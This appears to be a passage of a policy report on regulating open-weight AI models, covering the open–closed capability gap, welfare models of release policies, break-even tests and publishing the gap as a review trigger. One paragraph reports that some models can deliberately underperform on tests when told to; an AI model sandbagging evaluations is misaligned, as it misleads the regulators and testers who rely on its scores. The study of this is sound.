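Researchers might learn more from OpenRouter's records. They could compare customers who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar customers who had not, looking at which models each group used during the outage and after 1 July. If the Fable 5 users moved to open models more often and stayed with them, that would be evidence of lasting substitution.

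The episode shows how completely a government can control a closed model at home. A single order aimed at foreigners cut off access for everyone, including Americans, on the day it arrived. The episode shows much less about how a rule on open weights would work, because no developer could have switched off a model that people had already downloaded. It also doesn't show how attackers would respond, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could try the same substitutes as everyone else.

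The US order also treated access to a hosted model as an export, whereas China's draft export rules exempt such access and control transfers of the model itself.

### What moves the gap apart from regulation

The gap between open and closed models changes for many reasons, so simply comparing it before and after a rule would wrongly attribute the whole change to the rule. Compute is one of the most important of these reasons. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in data centres outside China. *Recursive Self-Denial* (Goujon and Reynolds, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how such policies could affect the ratio of computing power installed in the US to that available to Chinese companies.

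| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows fast | Ratio in 2030 if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals that give China access through US cloud companies | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement of controls on chips and remote access | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Strict enforcement makes a large difference by 2030 only if Chinese chip production grows slowly. Goujon and Reynolds think a muddled path between the two policies is more likely than either. Controls can also encourage the industry they are meant to hold back. Stout cites a study that found Chinese firms affected by a 2007 US export rule imported fewer controlled goods at first, but then spent more on research and filed more patents.

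*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that general capability rises with the logarithm of compute. If so, doubling the American compute advantage from 6 to 12 times would increase the part of the capability gap that comes from compute by about 39 per cent (log 12 / log 6 ≈ 1.39), assuming both sides spend the same share of their compute on training.

Distillation, by contrast, helps weaker developers catch up. According to Stout, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July 2026 that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale to build Kimi K3. The allegation also involved restricted Nvidia servers reached through Thailand. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so Fable's outputs probably affected only the last stages of training.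 Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

If distillation matters as much as American officials believe, technical defences could widen the gap between open and closed models without any new law. Zhou describes an Anthropic defence called "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing conversation history to draw out the model's reasoning. The company also strengthened the separation between its models.

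Developers also need data and people. Epoch AI found in 2025 that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had roughly tripled each year since 2022. Lambert expects open models to stay closer to the frontier in programming than in medicine or law, because so much code is public. A developer's ability to recruit may depend partly on releasing its models openly. Webster observes that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups how open releases can help them attract staff and investors. Restricting releases could therefore weaken a developer even if it kept the same access to chips and data.

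If closed laboratories sold restricted models such as Mythos Preview sooner, the measured gap would also jump, even if no open developer had slowed down.

An assessor can separate these causes from a rule's effect by comparing skills that the rule covers with skills it does not. A rule triggered by hacking tests should widen the gap in hacking more than in translation. If both gaps widen by similar amounts, chip controls or better defences against distillation are more likely causes. The comparison is imperfect, since blocking a general model also withholds skills the rule does not cover, but it is better than comparing one overall figure before and after the rule.

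### Opposing forecasts of the gap

Lambert forecast in April 2026 that the best open models would soon fall further behind closed ones in overall capability. He estimated that leading closed models had three to five trillion parameters and the largest open ones about one trillion. He also thought closed models were much more dependable as agents on varied tasks, while open models kept up mainly on well-known benchmarks. Moonshot has since published a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the size gap has probably shrunk. But open models lag further behind on private benchmarks, which supports his point about dependability.

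The gap between open and closed models could widen much faster if AI systems begin to build their successors without human help. Goujon and Reynolds judge that this is not yet possible but may be near. They describe a dispute over whether it would give the leading developer a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. If the advantage were decisive, the best closed models could move far ahead of open ones regardless of what governments decided about open weights.

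Stout expects the gap to stay small. He takes Kimi K3 as evidence that open models trail closed ones by quarters rather than years, and argues that parts of the model market are becoming a commodity. One of his opponents, OpenAI's Dean Ball, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. If Ball is right, the gap might narrow partly through slower progress at the frontier rather than faster progress by open developers.

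Fogelson and colleagues show that the answer also depends on the measure. They compare a frontier developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The difference in their models' errors at predicting text is

difference = A × C_fixed^(−α) − A × C_frontier^(−α)

where C is compute adjusted for better algorithms and hardware, and A and α are constants. Both terms shrink towards zero as compute grows, so the difference eventually disappears. The same holds for any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score that can't exceed 100 per cent. On a measure without a ceiling, the frontier developer can keep its lead or extend it forever. That happens unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

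Both forecasts can be right when tasks are long. Suppose a frontier model fails at 1 per cent of steps and a cheaper model at 2 per cent, and that the failures are independent. The frontier model has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and the cheaper model has an even chance of completing 34. If both models later make a tenth as many mistakes, the gap in success per step shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1. But the number of steps each model has an even chance of completing rises to about 693 for the frontier model and 346 for the cheaper one, so that gap grows from 35 steps to about 347.

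Breaking into a network takes many steps, so the length of task a model can complete matters more for hacking than how reliably it performs each step. But once a model can finish a typical attack, being able to complete one ten times longer may add little danger. The work of Fogelson and colleagues also fits hobbyists and small laboratories better than it fits Moonshot, whose largest model nearly tripled in size between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3. Developers who keep increasing their spending could stay closer to the frontier than the formula suggests.

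An assessor should test a rule against both a widening and a narrowing gap between open and closed models. If open models fall further behind, a capability threshold set at today's frontier will cover few of them for some time. If they catch up, the threshold will soon cover most leading open releases.

### Whether China will restrict its own releases

Chinese policy could change the supply of open models more than any American or European rule. Webster, writing before the October draft, gave several reasons why the Chinese government had allowed open releases. Such releases spread the use of Chinese technology around the world, help start-ups raise money and challenge the high prices of American companies. They also help Chinese developers, who have few advanced chips and struggle to serve many customers while training their next models, because publishing the weights lets other companies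 provide the computers.

The shortage of chips therefore makes open release more attractive to Chinese companies. If the US let them rent more American computing power, they might build stronger models and find it easier to keep those models closed. Looser chip controls could narrow the gap between Chinese and American models but widen the gap between open and closed models.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a crackdown, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China. He considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change. The commerce ministry's explanation of the October draft, published by Xinhua, is consistent with Webster's view. In it, the ministry warns that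 tools for generating malicious code could reach "non-state actors" and be used against critical infrastructure.

The draft's temporary registration system lets officials tighten control without waiting for the final catalogue. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce asks exporters to name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. A free public download has no single recipient or destination, so officials have to decide how to apply the form. They accepted registrations from DeepSeek and MiniMax within days. The notice also allows the ministry to demand registration in further cases just by announcing them.

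Selective restrictions look much more likely than a general halt. The promise of automatic licences and the releases since October suggest that officials still want most models to be open, but the July talks with leading companies show that they have considered keeping the best ones in China. As a starting estimate, there might be a one-in-ten chance of a general halt within a year, and a one-in-three chance that the government holds back at least one leading model because of its hacking ability. These numbers are judgements, and a serious attack on Chinese infrastructure using a Chinese open model would raise both.

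## Combining the estimates and choosing between rules

Combining the estimates of misuse, lag, benefits and responses involves trade-offs. A short lag behind closed models makes open models more useful to both hospitals and attackers. When users can easily switch to another model, a rule prevents less harm but also removes fewer benefits. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, combines the estimates in one economic model, which starts from the point that withholding a model delays only those who can't get something comparable elsewhere.

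### The welfare model

Commey compares four things a developer could do with a finished model that is useful for both attack and defence:

- **Controlled access.** The developer keeps the weights and offers a monitored service.
- **Defender-first window.** Selected defenders get the model at once, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights.** The developer publishes immediately, with default safeguards such as trained refusals.
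- **Minimally restricted open weights.** The developer publishes immediately with almost no safeguards.

Three groups respond to restrictions on release. Sophisticated attackers who can't get the model look for a substitute through theft, distillation, resold access or a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly act when access is easy. Defenders are spread across many organisations and also look for substitutes.

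Under controlled access, each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute, so the probability of having one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute. Whenever attackers find substitutes faster, a restriction gives them more time with the capability than it gives defenders.

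Harm depends on a gap between attackers and defenders, which is different from the gap between open and closed models:

gap = 0.05 + 1.10 × S − (0.95 + 0.55 × n) × D

S changes from 0 to 1 when attackers get the capability, and D does the same when defenders get it. Defenders' reach, n, is the share of the software and organisations at risk that they cover. Commey sets it at 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 during a defender-first window and 1 after open release. Default safeguards also obstruct legitimate work, which cuts the defenders' term by 13 per cent.

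Yearly harm is log(1 + e^(1.6 × gap)) / 1.6, which rises faster as the gap widens. If both sides have the capability under controlled access, the gap is 0.10 and the harm is 0.49. If only attackers have it, the gap is 1.15 and the harm is 1.24.

Commey then adds up each policy's benefits and subtracts this harm and the opportunistic misuse, discounting later years. He also subtracts a one-time penalty for publishing, because nobody can recall the weights. The penalty covers only the losses caused by this permanence, and he sets it at 0.38 with safeguards and 0.52 without. His equations and starting values give the following breakdown, in arbitrary units.

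| | Controlled access | Defender-first window | Safeguarded open | Minimally restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of access | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Harm from the attack–defence gap | −1.62 | −1.04 | −1.03 | −0.81 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.67 | −1.77 |
| Irreversible release | 0 | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.52 |
| Cost of running the window | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1.46 | −1.07 | −1.11 | −1.96 |

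The defender-first window ranks first, with a best length of 1.72 years. Its lead over safeguarded open release is very small, and a window of that length would rank below safeguarded release if it cost about a quarter more to run. Minimally restricted release ranks last because of opportunistic misuse. Default safeguards prevent 62 per cent of that misuse in the model, even though sophisticated attackers can remove them.

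### What reverses the ranking

Commey chose these values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so it is more useful to ask how much they would have to change for controlled access to match safeguarded open release. A large enough change in any one of these inputs would do this.

| Input | Starting value | Value at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers' average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | About 3 years |
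| Yearly cost of opportunistic misuse, before safeguards | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| One-time cost of irreversible release | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Yearly benefit of safeguarded open weights | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The defender-first window would still rank above both in each case. Controlled access ranks first when misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find substitutes, and minimally restricted release ranks first when misuse is so low that safeguards have little to prevent.

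Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open release did best in 44 per cent, the window in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimally restricted release in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges he allowed, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access did best in 32 per cent, almost as often as safeguarded open release. Its share also fell from 31.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range for benefits to 6.5 per cent in the highest, a larger change than for attackers' speed in finding substitutes.

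All these runs used a discount rate of 35 per cent a year. *The Green Book*, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising government proposals, uses 3.5 per cent. At that rate, safeguarded release would lead controlled access by about 5 units instead of 0.35. A high rate may be a reasonable stand-in for how quickly models become obsolete, but an assessor should test it.

A defender-first window gives a real head start only if defenders deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability is

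μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's μ of 2.5 means that deployment takes about five months on average. At that rate, a window of 1.72 years succeeds 72 per cent of the time, a three-month window 42 per cent, and a two-week window, like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, 9 per cent. If attackers also needed only five months on average, even an endless window would succeed 51 per cent of the time.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for such early-access windows. In its simulations, a defender must find a flaw, then build, test and ship a fix, and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, either directly or by working backwards from the fix, and exploit it. Giving both sides a stronger model at the same time therefore produces more attacks and barely helps defenders. Early access for defenders beat both immediate release and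 withholding the model from everyone in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations. For Claude Mythos Preview, the best window was 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two.

But Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay a full model generation behind until the window closes. A foreign release or a reseller could give attackers a comparable model after a month, which is why Commey's estimates of substitution matter. They also took their success rates from a panel of AI-simulated experts, so the exact number of weeks deserves little weight.

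### A simpler example

Most assessors won't have values for thirteen inputs, so this example uses seven. All its numbers are invented except the lag, which is close to recent estimates for hacking.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Lag between closed and open models | 5 months |
| W | Time defenders need to prepare | 10 months |
| d | Delay the rule achieves after substitution | Varies |
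| s | Share of misuse with no substitute | 40% |
| H | Harm per month while defenders are unprepared | $100 million |
| V | Benefit of open access per month | $20 million |
| C | Cost of complying | $30 million |

Defenders start preparing when the closed model appears. The open model would arrive in month 5, but they finish in month 10, so they are exposed for five months. If W is at least as long as L,

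harm averted = s × H × min(d, W − L)

cost = V × d + C

| Delay achieved | Harm averted | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $40m | $50m | −$10m |
| 2 months | $80m | $70m | +$10m |
| 5 months | $200m | $130m | +$70m |
| 8 months | $200m | $190m | +$10m |
| 12 months | $200m | $270m | −$70m |

Delaying a release beyond five months prevents no further harm, because defenders are ready by then, but each extra month still costs users $20 million. The rule has a net benefit only if the delay lasts between 1.5 and 8.5 months.

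Suppose the law sets a five-month delay, but a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model after two months. Attackers and lawful users can both switch to it, so d is 2 rather than 5, and the net gain is $10 million instead of $70 million.

The break-even test finds the value of each input at which the rule stops being worthwhile. *The Green Book* (2026) calls these switching values and says they should be calculated for any preferred option.

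| Input | Example | Break-even with a 5-month delay | Break-even with a 2-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 40% | 26% | 35% |
| H | $100m | $65m | $87.5m |
| V | $20m | $34m | $25m |
| C | $30m | $100m | $40m |

Halving s, halving H or doubling V would each make the cost to users equal the harm averted in every month of delay up to the fifth. The rule would then produce a net loss equal to its $30 million compliance cost, or a larger loss if the delay lasted longer than five months.

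The result also depends on W, which is hard to estimate. Landolt and colleagues use 63 days as the average time to fix a known flaw in the software sector. If every defender were that quick, they would all be ready before the open model arrived, and a delay would avert no harm. A clinic with old equipment, though, may need more than a year. If the harm instead fell steadily from $100 million a month to zero between months 5 and 10, a five-month delay would avert only $100 million, and the rule would produce a net loss of $30 million.

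### Where the example fails

If defences never catch up, W has no end and no longer limits how long delay is useful. With these numbers, each extra month of delay then gains $20 million, so under the formula, the model should be withheld until a substitute appears. Some biological risks may fit this case, but a small error in s or H could lead to a permanent and unjustified ban.

A rule also applies to a series of releases. If developers publish a leading open model every four months and the rule delays each one by five months, the delays overlap, and adding them up counts some of the same losses twice. It is better to compare a future in which open models stay five months behind with one in which they stay ten months behind. Compliance costs recur with each release and total $90 million a year for three models.

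The monthly benefit also changes over time. If an open model's value halved every twelve weeks, like the revenue shares that Zhang and colleagues measured, a five-month delay would destroy about 71 per cent of it. Other benefits build up as start-ups, researchers and hosting companies invest in a model that they can keep. If the delay drove some of them away for good, at a cost of another $2 million a month for three years, the extra $72 million would turn the $70 million gain into a $2 million loss.

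### Tail risks and irreversible release

An average monthly harm can hide a small chance of an enormous loss. The Green Book warns that confidence intervals often miss such tail risks, and gives a pandemic as an example.

One starting point is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if leading models had to stay closed and resist jailbreaks and if synthetic DNA makers had to screen their customers and orders.

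The drop from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent would save at least 850 lives a year on average. At an illustrative $10 million per life, that is worth about $700 million a month, far more than any benefit in the example. But the forecast combines closed weights with screening. If a rule on open weights accounted for a tenth of the drop, it would avert about $70 million in harm a month and easily pass the break-even test, but if it accounted for only a hundredth, it would avert $7 million and fail. An assessor should therefore ask experts about each measure separately. The experts may also misjudge the risk. Most of them expected AI to match a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

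For dangers with no record of past losses, *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes having people write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and asking underwriters, who price risks for insurers, to estimate the probability and cost of each. This makes the assumptions visible but not necessarily accurate, and someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Maritime regulators borrowed their ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, which had better statistics (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024), but AI regulators have no obvious industry to borrow from.

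Because nobody can undo a release, a delay that a government can later end has a value of its own. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and its benefits are worth $20 million a month for a year. The expected harm from publishing now is $100 million. A perfect two-month test would cost $40 million in lost benefits, plus an expected $20 million from withholding the model for the rest of the year if it proved dangerous. Testing first would therefore save $40 million. If the test caught only half of dangerous models, the expected harm from those it missed would raise the total cost to $100 million, the same as publishing now.

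A review can thus be worthwhile even when it averts too little harm through delay alone to justify the delay, as with the one-month delay in the earlier table. This is true only if the review reveals something that would change the decision and no equivalent model appears in the meantime. The Green Book recommends this kind of analysis for choices that are hard to reverse, but warns that guessed probabilities can make the answer look more precise than it is.

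### How the inputs produce rival policies

People who disagree about open weights often disagree about a few of these inputs.

| Policy | Assumptions that support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the most capable models | Few substitutes, slow defences, large tail risks | An equivalent foreign release |
| Test first, then release in stages | Tests catch most dangers, and defenders use the time | Tests that miss dangerous models, or defenders who stay unprepared |
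| Publish with safeguards | Foreign models arrive anyway, and safeguards stop casual misuse | Attackers widely using altered copies |
| Leave releases alone | Very short delays, benefits that build up | Serious attacks that relied on a new open model |

Hedlin supports the third policy, arguing that the United States should develop safer open-weight models because it would otherwise leave the field to China. Özcan and colleagues favour staged release. Both views depend partly on what the Chinese government does. If China stopped publishing its best models, an American restriction would cause a longer delay, and each month of that delay would also harm lawful users more.

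Legal scholars disagree about what to do when nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites Sunstein's view that it then makes sense to seek a large margin of safety at the lowest possible cost. McGinnis sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks", arguing that such regulation would hold back extraordinary benefits. More data on hacking would not settle this dispute, which is about how much to give up for protection against a risk of unknown probability.

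Companies' preferences are weak evidence about which policy is best for society. Commey points out that a developer that sells access to its models profits from restrictions on open weights whether or not they make anyone safer. Another developer may publish weights to undercut a competitor while others suffer the harm from misuse.

The evidence a government needs also depends on the rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that rules that prevent deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis, whereas duties such as registering a model often have little downside. A government could therefore require disclosure and testing while most of the inputs are still uncertain. It should block or delay a model only if the benefit of doing so passes the break-even test for the specific danger that model poses. If two rules come out nearly equal, the one that is easier to reverse is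 better.

### A one-page assessment template

An assessment could begin with six entries:

- **Rule and baseline:** the legal text, the models it covers, and what would happen without it.
- **Groups affected:** each type of attacker, defender and lawful user, with the substitutes open to them.
- **Time horizon:** the period over which the assessment counts harms and benefits.
- **Result:** the preferred rule, the runner-up, and the difference between them.
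- **Switching values:** how far each main input can move before the choice changes.
- **Review date:** six months after the decision, or sooner if a trigger below occurs.

The ranges in this table reflect the evidence in December 2026.

| Quantity | Source | Starting range | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag (L) | Tests of the specific skill | 4 to 7 months for hacking, unknown for biology | A leading open or closed model comes out |
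| Preparation time (W) | Records of how fast organisations install fixes | 2 months to over a year, perhaps endless in biology | Defenders miss a promised deadline |
| Achieved delay (d) | Developers' plans, foreign rules, compliance by hosts | Zero to the period set in law | An equivalent foreign model appears |
| Share without a substitute (s) | Investigations of real attacks | No measured range, so give the break-even value | Agencies publish new incident data |
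| Monthly harm (H) | Losses by type of attacker | No agreed range, so use low, central and high cases | Attacks rise or running a model gets much cheaper |
| Monthly benefit (V) | Prices, usage and surveys of adopters | 3 to 7 per cent of customers' spending if all open models fall back a month | A close substitute appears or disappears |
| Compliance cost (C) | Developers' and testers' accounts | About $18,000 for basic tampering tests, over $1 million for expert ones | The required tests change |
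| Tail risk | Expert forecasts and written scenarios | 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year for a large human-caused epidemic | A model passes a danger threshold or someone strips its safeguards |

National guidance may add requirements. In the United States, agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* reports that in January 2025 the government rescinded the 2023 update of its guidance on these assessments. Under the Green Book, assessors should also correct for optimism, because policies usually deliver less and cost more than their designers expect. In the example with a five-month delay, the rule would still be justified if it averted up to 35 per cent less harm than estimated.

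The review date should be firm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed. If the rule expired unless the government renewed it, an ineffective measure would be less likely to become entrenched. Reviewing the rule whenever an important trigger occurs would also reduce the risk of leaving people exposed.

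## Publishing the gap and tying policy to it

The capability gap could itself be one trigger for reviewing a rule. A government could regularly measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, publish the result, and decide in advance what it will do if the gap changes. Many governments already treat inflation this way. Households plan with the official figure, some pensions rise with it automatically, and central banks try to hold it near a target. A published gap could likewise help defenders plan, trigger a review or funding, or serve as a target.

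### Where the idea comes from

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) contains the fullest official version of this approach. The agency found too little evidence to restrict open weights or to rule out restricting them in the future. It recommended that the government continually collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it.

Officials would track the capability gap between open and closed models and compare how fast each improves on complex tasks. They would also measure how long they have to prepare, which the *Recommendations* chapter of the same NTIA report calls the "policymaking runway". This time matters because restrictions work best before anyone has published a model with the capability in question.

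For each risk, the government would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each one and a list of possible responses. In NTIA's example, AI helps someone make a weapon, and the indicators are how much training the person still needs and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a master's degree could succeed with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the agency in charge would consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If the weapon still required a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the agency would do nothing. The length of the runway affects only how quickly officials have to choose a response.

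Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the same interval an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments can't keep a dangerous capability out of circulation indefinitely, because the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years, so a permanent ban would have to grow more invasive while achieving less. She would use the time to educate infrastructure operators, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

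Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting better as well as by delaying releases. Toner supports modest delays but warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

AISI applies the same idea to hacking, for defenders who can already use the best closed models.

### Official figures and the lack of a formal proposal

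Explicit proposals for an official gap figure are rare. NTIA comes closest, since it wants the government to "assess and monitor" the runway, but it does not call for regular publication. Neither do Toner or AISI.

Two government bodies have published estimates anyway. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used other organisations' data to put the general gap at four to eight months. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It scored the model at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260 on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high.

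CAISI's estimate compares American models with Chinese ones, as did its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. The gap between the US and China matches the gap between open and closed models only while the best open models are Chinese and Chinese companies publish their best models. If Amazon's Ergo overtook Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap between open and closed models would shrink, but the gap between the US and China would not.

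### Information for defenders

Publishing the gap without tying policy to it costs little and restricts nobody. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. A hospital could therefore have expected an open-weight model of similar ability between October and January. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released within that period, on 4 November. This is only one case, and AISI had warned that its July results could not be used to predict whether open models would reproduce the latest advances.

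A published lag could also give defenders false confidence, because some attackers don't wait for an open release. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, points out that outsiders gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a few partners. At Commey's illustrative rates, a third of sophisticated attackers would find a substitute within five months, compared with a quarter of defenders. Opportunistic attackers have few other routes, so the published lag best describes their wait.

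Toner notes that new techniques could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The gap would then give defenders no warning. A sensible notice to hospitals would therefore give the earliest plausible date as well as the expected one.

### What a sound publication would contain

The measurement problems of 2025 and 2026 suggest what an official publication should include.

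| Component | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Separate figures for general ability, hacking and biology | Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability but scored less than half as much as leading US models at building exploits |
| Lag and points together | Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in a month just because time passed |
| A range for both | CAISI gave margins of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro's score but not for its eight-month lag |
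| Released and unreleased frontiers | Developers use some models internally for months before selling them |
| Running cost against fixed comparison models | DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 98 per cent less per task than Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's tests, but between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini in CAISI's |
| A fixed schedule | AISI measured the 2025 lag in hacking internally but did not publish it until July 2026 |
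| An independent publisher | Governments and companies both have reasons to prefer a particular result |

On Raschka's figures, the general entry for 3 December 2026 would show a lag of 93 days and a gap of 31 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro (337) and Claude Fable 5.2 (368). The biology entry would be empty, but AISI could probably fill it without revealing its questions, because it already runs private tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning.

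The publisher should choose its tests before seeing results and keep some private. V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on the set CAISI had fixed in advance. Developers might also aim for a low score if a high one would trigger a restriction. AISI found that some models can deliberately underperform when told to, although it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Fine-tuning an open model before testing it could help reveal skills its developer had hidden.

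Tests also go out of date. Cloutier and colleagues warn that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". The publisher could replace some of its tests each year and keep enough of the old ones to compare scores across years.

A single index can produce a misleading forecast. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended the trend on a popular index and found that open models' lag behind closed ones would reach zero on 3 December. He then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open model was still three months behind on Raschka's related index.

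Measuring the unreleased frontier requires information that only developers have. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* recommends a voluntary pilot in which laboratories would tell the government about their capability evaluations and use of computing power. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* already gives a rough estimate for Anthropic, using a chart from the independent evaluator METR to compare the company's internal and public models between late February and late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points. If that scale matches the one Epoch AI uses, the average gap between open models and Anthropic's internal ones would be roughly 13 points instead of 8. To protect commercial secrets, a government could publish such figures as a broad range after a delay.

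The body that publishes the gap should not also promote the industry. CAISI describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so foreign readers may distrust its finding that Chinese models are far behind. The finding may well be right, since Epoch AI got a similar result on private benchmarks. Supporters of open models also have a result they would prefer. Mozilla says open models have "caught up" on capability and price, although it estimates the lag at 4.4 months. A national statistics office, or an institute with guaranteed funding and no power over AI companies, would be easier to trust.

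### A trigger for review or funding

A trigger commits the government to a response before a crisis. When the lag shortens, for example, the government could release money to help hospitals install security updates. The trigger could also make policy more predictable for developers. The news site Forkast reports that the US administration might stop exempting open models from its security reviews "as technology advances". With a published trigger, developers would know when to expect that change.

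AISI's figures can be used to test a hypothetical UK rule, adopted at the start of 2025, that applied whenever the midpoint of AISI's estimated lag in hacking fell below six months. Ministers would then have 30 days to review their policy on open weights and would release emergency funds for defenders.

| Period | AISI's estimate | Effect of the rule | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months, midpoint 8 | None | Open models are well behind |
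| April 2026 | No new estimate | None | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 make some of the largest advances AISI has seen |
| July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, midpoint 5.5 | Review and funding | GLM-5.2 is the best open model at hacking |
| December 2026 | About 5 months | Funding continues | Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5 |

AISI published its July estimate mid-month, so the review would have ended in mid-August. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 at about that time and published the weights two weeks later. The rule would have helped, but mostly by luck. Defenders could first see the new danger in April, when the closed models advanced, but the rule would have done nothing then. An advance by closed models doesn't shorten the lag, so a trigger based on the lag can fail to activate when defenders most need to start work.

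Small changes in wording would also have changed the result. If the rule had applied whenever any part of the range was six months or less, it would have taken effect in 2025. If it had required the whole range to be below six months, it would not have taken effect in July 2026. The choice of test matters as much. GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on AISI's short tasks (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*) but almost seven months behind in the simulated network. In October, Barry's estimate of six to seven months would have ended the funding just as AI-assisted attacks were rising.

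A trigger based on capability would have released the funds sooner. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly tested model had completed any of its long attack scenarios by the end of 2025. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 followed that summer. If the first success by a closed model had released the funds, defenders would have had several months to prepare before an open model could do the same. They could have roughly estimated that time from the measured lag. NTIA's scheme likewise chooses the response based on the danger and uses the runway to decide how quickly to act.

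The triggered review would still have to decide what to do about a particular model. Commey recommends asking how soon each group of attackers and defenders could get a substitute, how much the release would add to what they can do, and how many new users it would reach. Reviewers cannot answer any of these questions from a lag in months, so the lag should trigger a review but not decide its outcome.

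### A target that policy tries to hold

A government could go further and try to keep the gap at a chosen size. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects in April 2026, called the existing gap of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" because it leaves time to monitor new capabilities and still allows a useful open ecosystem. A government that agreed with him might delay open releases whenever the gap became too short, though Lambert did not propose a target.

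Others want to reduce a gap by law. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes that companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, which he believes would slow AI development. The gap between open and closed released models would be close to zero, although companies could still keep stronger models for internal use. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to narrow the gap between internal and public models by barring a laboratory from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Brinton would limit laboratories' internal research to models they have already released. Patel's and Brinton's rules could each widen the measured gap between open and closed models, because the public would get stronger closed models sooner.

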